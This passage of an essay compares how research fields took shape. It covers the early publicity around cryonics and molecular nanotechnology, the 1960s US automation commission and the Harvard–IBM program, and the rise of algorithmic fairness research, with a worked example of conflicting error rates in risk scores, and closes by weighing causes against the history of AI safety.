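According to Muehlhauser, advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology made the same mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and the press was interested. This annoyed scientists in the nearest disciplines, cryobiology and chemistry, who thought their own work deserved the attention more. Some of these scientists also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing these disciplines, from which they could most easily have recruited.

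According to a history by a cryonics advocate, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep new cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Some wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers to urge it to shut cryonics down. Muehlhauser points out that the source is hardly neutral, but he thinks the hostility may have slowed the field.

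Drexler's supporters lost out in a different way, because the name "nanotechnology" attracted government money that went to other researchers. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology program, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of this kind.

A simpler explanation for both failures is that the ideas may not work. Muehlhauser accepts that this could fully explain both, and he is very unsure whether the quarrels mattered. The history of AI safety is another reason for doubt. MIRI and Bostrom also addressed the public before most of the field's experiments existed, but AI safety then won over prominent insiders such as Russell, and *Concrete Problems* gave skeptics something to test. Early publicity may therefore be a handicap that a field can overcome if it later produces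 work that researchers in neighboring fields respect.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Americans worried about automation long before Watson, and their government took the worry seriously. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public in the mid-1960s. The dean of Washington's cathedral said automation worried him more than nuclear war, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). In 1964, a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists told President Johnson that machines were creating a class of people with no place in the labor force, and asked for a guaranteed income.

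That August, Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on the subject. Its 14 members included union leaders, executives, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Another member, IBM chairman Thomas J. Watson Jr., took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them.

In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines decided which workers lost their jobs, but total unemployment depended mainly on demand. The reasoning was a piece of arithmetic. To keep unemployment steady, an economy needs:

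growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − yearly fall in hours worked

If people produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the country has to buy more goods and services or unemployment will rise. From 1953 to 1960 American output grew by 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

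This explanation turned a new fear into a familiar problem of taxes and government spending. That December, The New York Review of Books published a sharp reply, in which the reviewer imagined a 1907 commission on the future of horses. The number of American horses was still rising then, so the commission might have recommended more spending to keep them all employed, but no amount of spending would have stopped tractors from replacing them. The reviewer thought the main question was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, and complained that the actual commission had avoided it.

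So researchers still had an important question to study, but by then few people were worried. Unemployment was 3.8 percent when the report appeared, according to Conversable Economist (2014). According to The American Interest, the debate ended "almost in an instant", and the Vietnam War and civil rights took its place. Automation began to eliminate many jobs in American industry after the recession of 1973–74, with hardly any public debate. People seem to have lost interest because high unemployment, the most visible symptom, went away. Downs expected them to lose interest when they saw what a solution would cost.

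The alarm did produce one large grant. In May 1964 IBM gave Harvard $5 million for a planned ten-year program on the social effects of technology and automation (Hertzberg, *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation*). The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'* (1969) reports that the university had first turned down a grant to study automation and employment because it found the subject too narrow. After four years, the researchers reported that technology had given most Americans more choice and a stronger sense of their own worth. The finding suited IBM, though the program's director said the company hadn't interfered.

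Cutcliffe (2001), in *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field*, calls the Harvard program the first major effort in science, technology and society, a field that studies how the three affect one another. The program closed early, mainly because of bureaucratic infighting, and published its final review in 1972. The field survived, and by 2001 American universities had nearly a hundred STS programs. But Cutcliffe traces the field to a much broader unease about pesticides, unsafe cars, nuclear power and the war. The alarm about jobs led to some early funding for the field, which mostly studied other things.

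Official backing therefore did little to make this alarm last. The commission had one year, and its members then went back to their jobs, as the AAAI panel's experts did in 2009. It recommended new university institutes, but for urban problems. Government commissions helped bioethics much more because some people were already studying its questions full-time when the commissions needed experts, and because hospitals had to act on the results for years afterward. Britain's AI Security Institute has a regular budget and permanent work, which gives it a better chance than the 1964 commission had.

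### Fairness research

Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether automated decisions treat some groups of people unjustly. It is part of AI ethics, which had no equivalent of the Kasparov match. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when systems in use began to cause "visible, documented harms".

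The best-known case concerns software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Within months, researchers had proved that both claims could be true at once.

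Suppose the software rates 1,000 people in each of two groups. In each group, it flags 60 percent of those who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

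A flag means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get one. The difference in the first row causes this, and no adjustment can equalize all these rates while that difference remains, unless the software makes no mistakes. Mathematicians can check the proof, and anyone with the data can recalculate the error rates. It is a moral question which kind of fairness a court should prefer, much like the questions bioethicists discuss.

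Even this famous case didn't start the field. Researchers held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, at one of the big AI conferences. A separate annual conference, now called FAccT, began in 2018, as did a conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI helped organize. Some of the best-known funding came after the first workshop. Several foundations and the investor Reid Hoffman announced a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance in January 2017, and the National Science Foundation and Amazon began a $20 million program on fairness in 2019.

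AI ethics has become about as large as AI safety, at least by number of conference papers. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, 2,959 matched only their ethics keywords, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords and 609 matched both. They found that 83 percent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category. By Bettencourt and Kaiser's standard, this suggests that ethics researchers have a network of their own, although Roytburg and Miller didn't test how separate this network is from the rest of machine learning.

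Fairness research shows that a field can form without a single spectacular event, and the lack of one may even have helped it grow. Every new system for hiring, lending or policing can produce another complaint and give journalists another reason to cover the subject.

### Which causes hold up?

| Case | Lasting field? | Money | Organizations at the start | Checkable problems | Technology kept advancing |
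| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioethics | Yes | $10–20 million | None devoted to it | Few | Yes |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Barely | Some philanthropy | Foresight Institute | Doubtful | Little progress toward Drexler's machines |
| Cryonics | Barely | Some philanthropy | Small companies | Doubtful | Little progress toward revival |
| 1960s automation | No, though it fed a broader one | $5 million from IBM | Universities, national commission | Yes | Yes |
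| Fairness | Yes | Grew after the first workshop | Universities, AI conferences | Yes | Yes |

None of the four causes is enough to create a field. The alarm about automation had money, eminent backers, measurable problems and a technology that kept advancing, yet people dropped the subject when unemployment fell. This is the clearest evidence that an alarm can fade even while the machines keep improving.

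Bioethics shows that a field needs neither existing organizations nor tractable problems. Bioethicists had no organizations until donors built them. The Dutch example suggests that a strong existing organization can even prevent a new field by keeping the questions for itself. Tractability may matter more for a field that has to win over engineers than for one that advises hospitals.

Money and advancing technology remain plausible explanations, but only in a modest form. Fairness researchers held their first workshop before the field's best-known funds existed, so a field doesn't need a large donor at the beginning. Both successful fields later got repeated funding, and both dealt with technologies that kept raising new cases. But with only two successes, many other things they had in common would fit the evidence equally well.

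Steady demand from outside the field may help explain why some alarms led to lasting research. Hospitals and courts had to make decisions about patients, and companies and public agencies had to defend decisions made with software. Nobody had to make decisions about molecular machines, because they didn't exist. This explanation comes from these cases, so they can't confirm it, and it fits AI safety only in part. Companies and governments now want tests of the most capable models, but in 2014 almost nobody outside MIRI and Bostrom's institute needed the results of their research.
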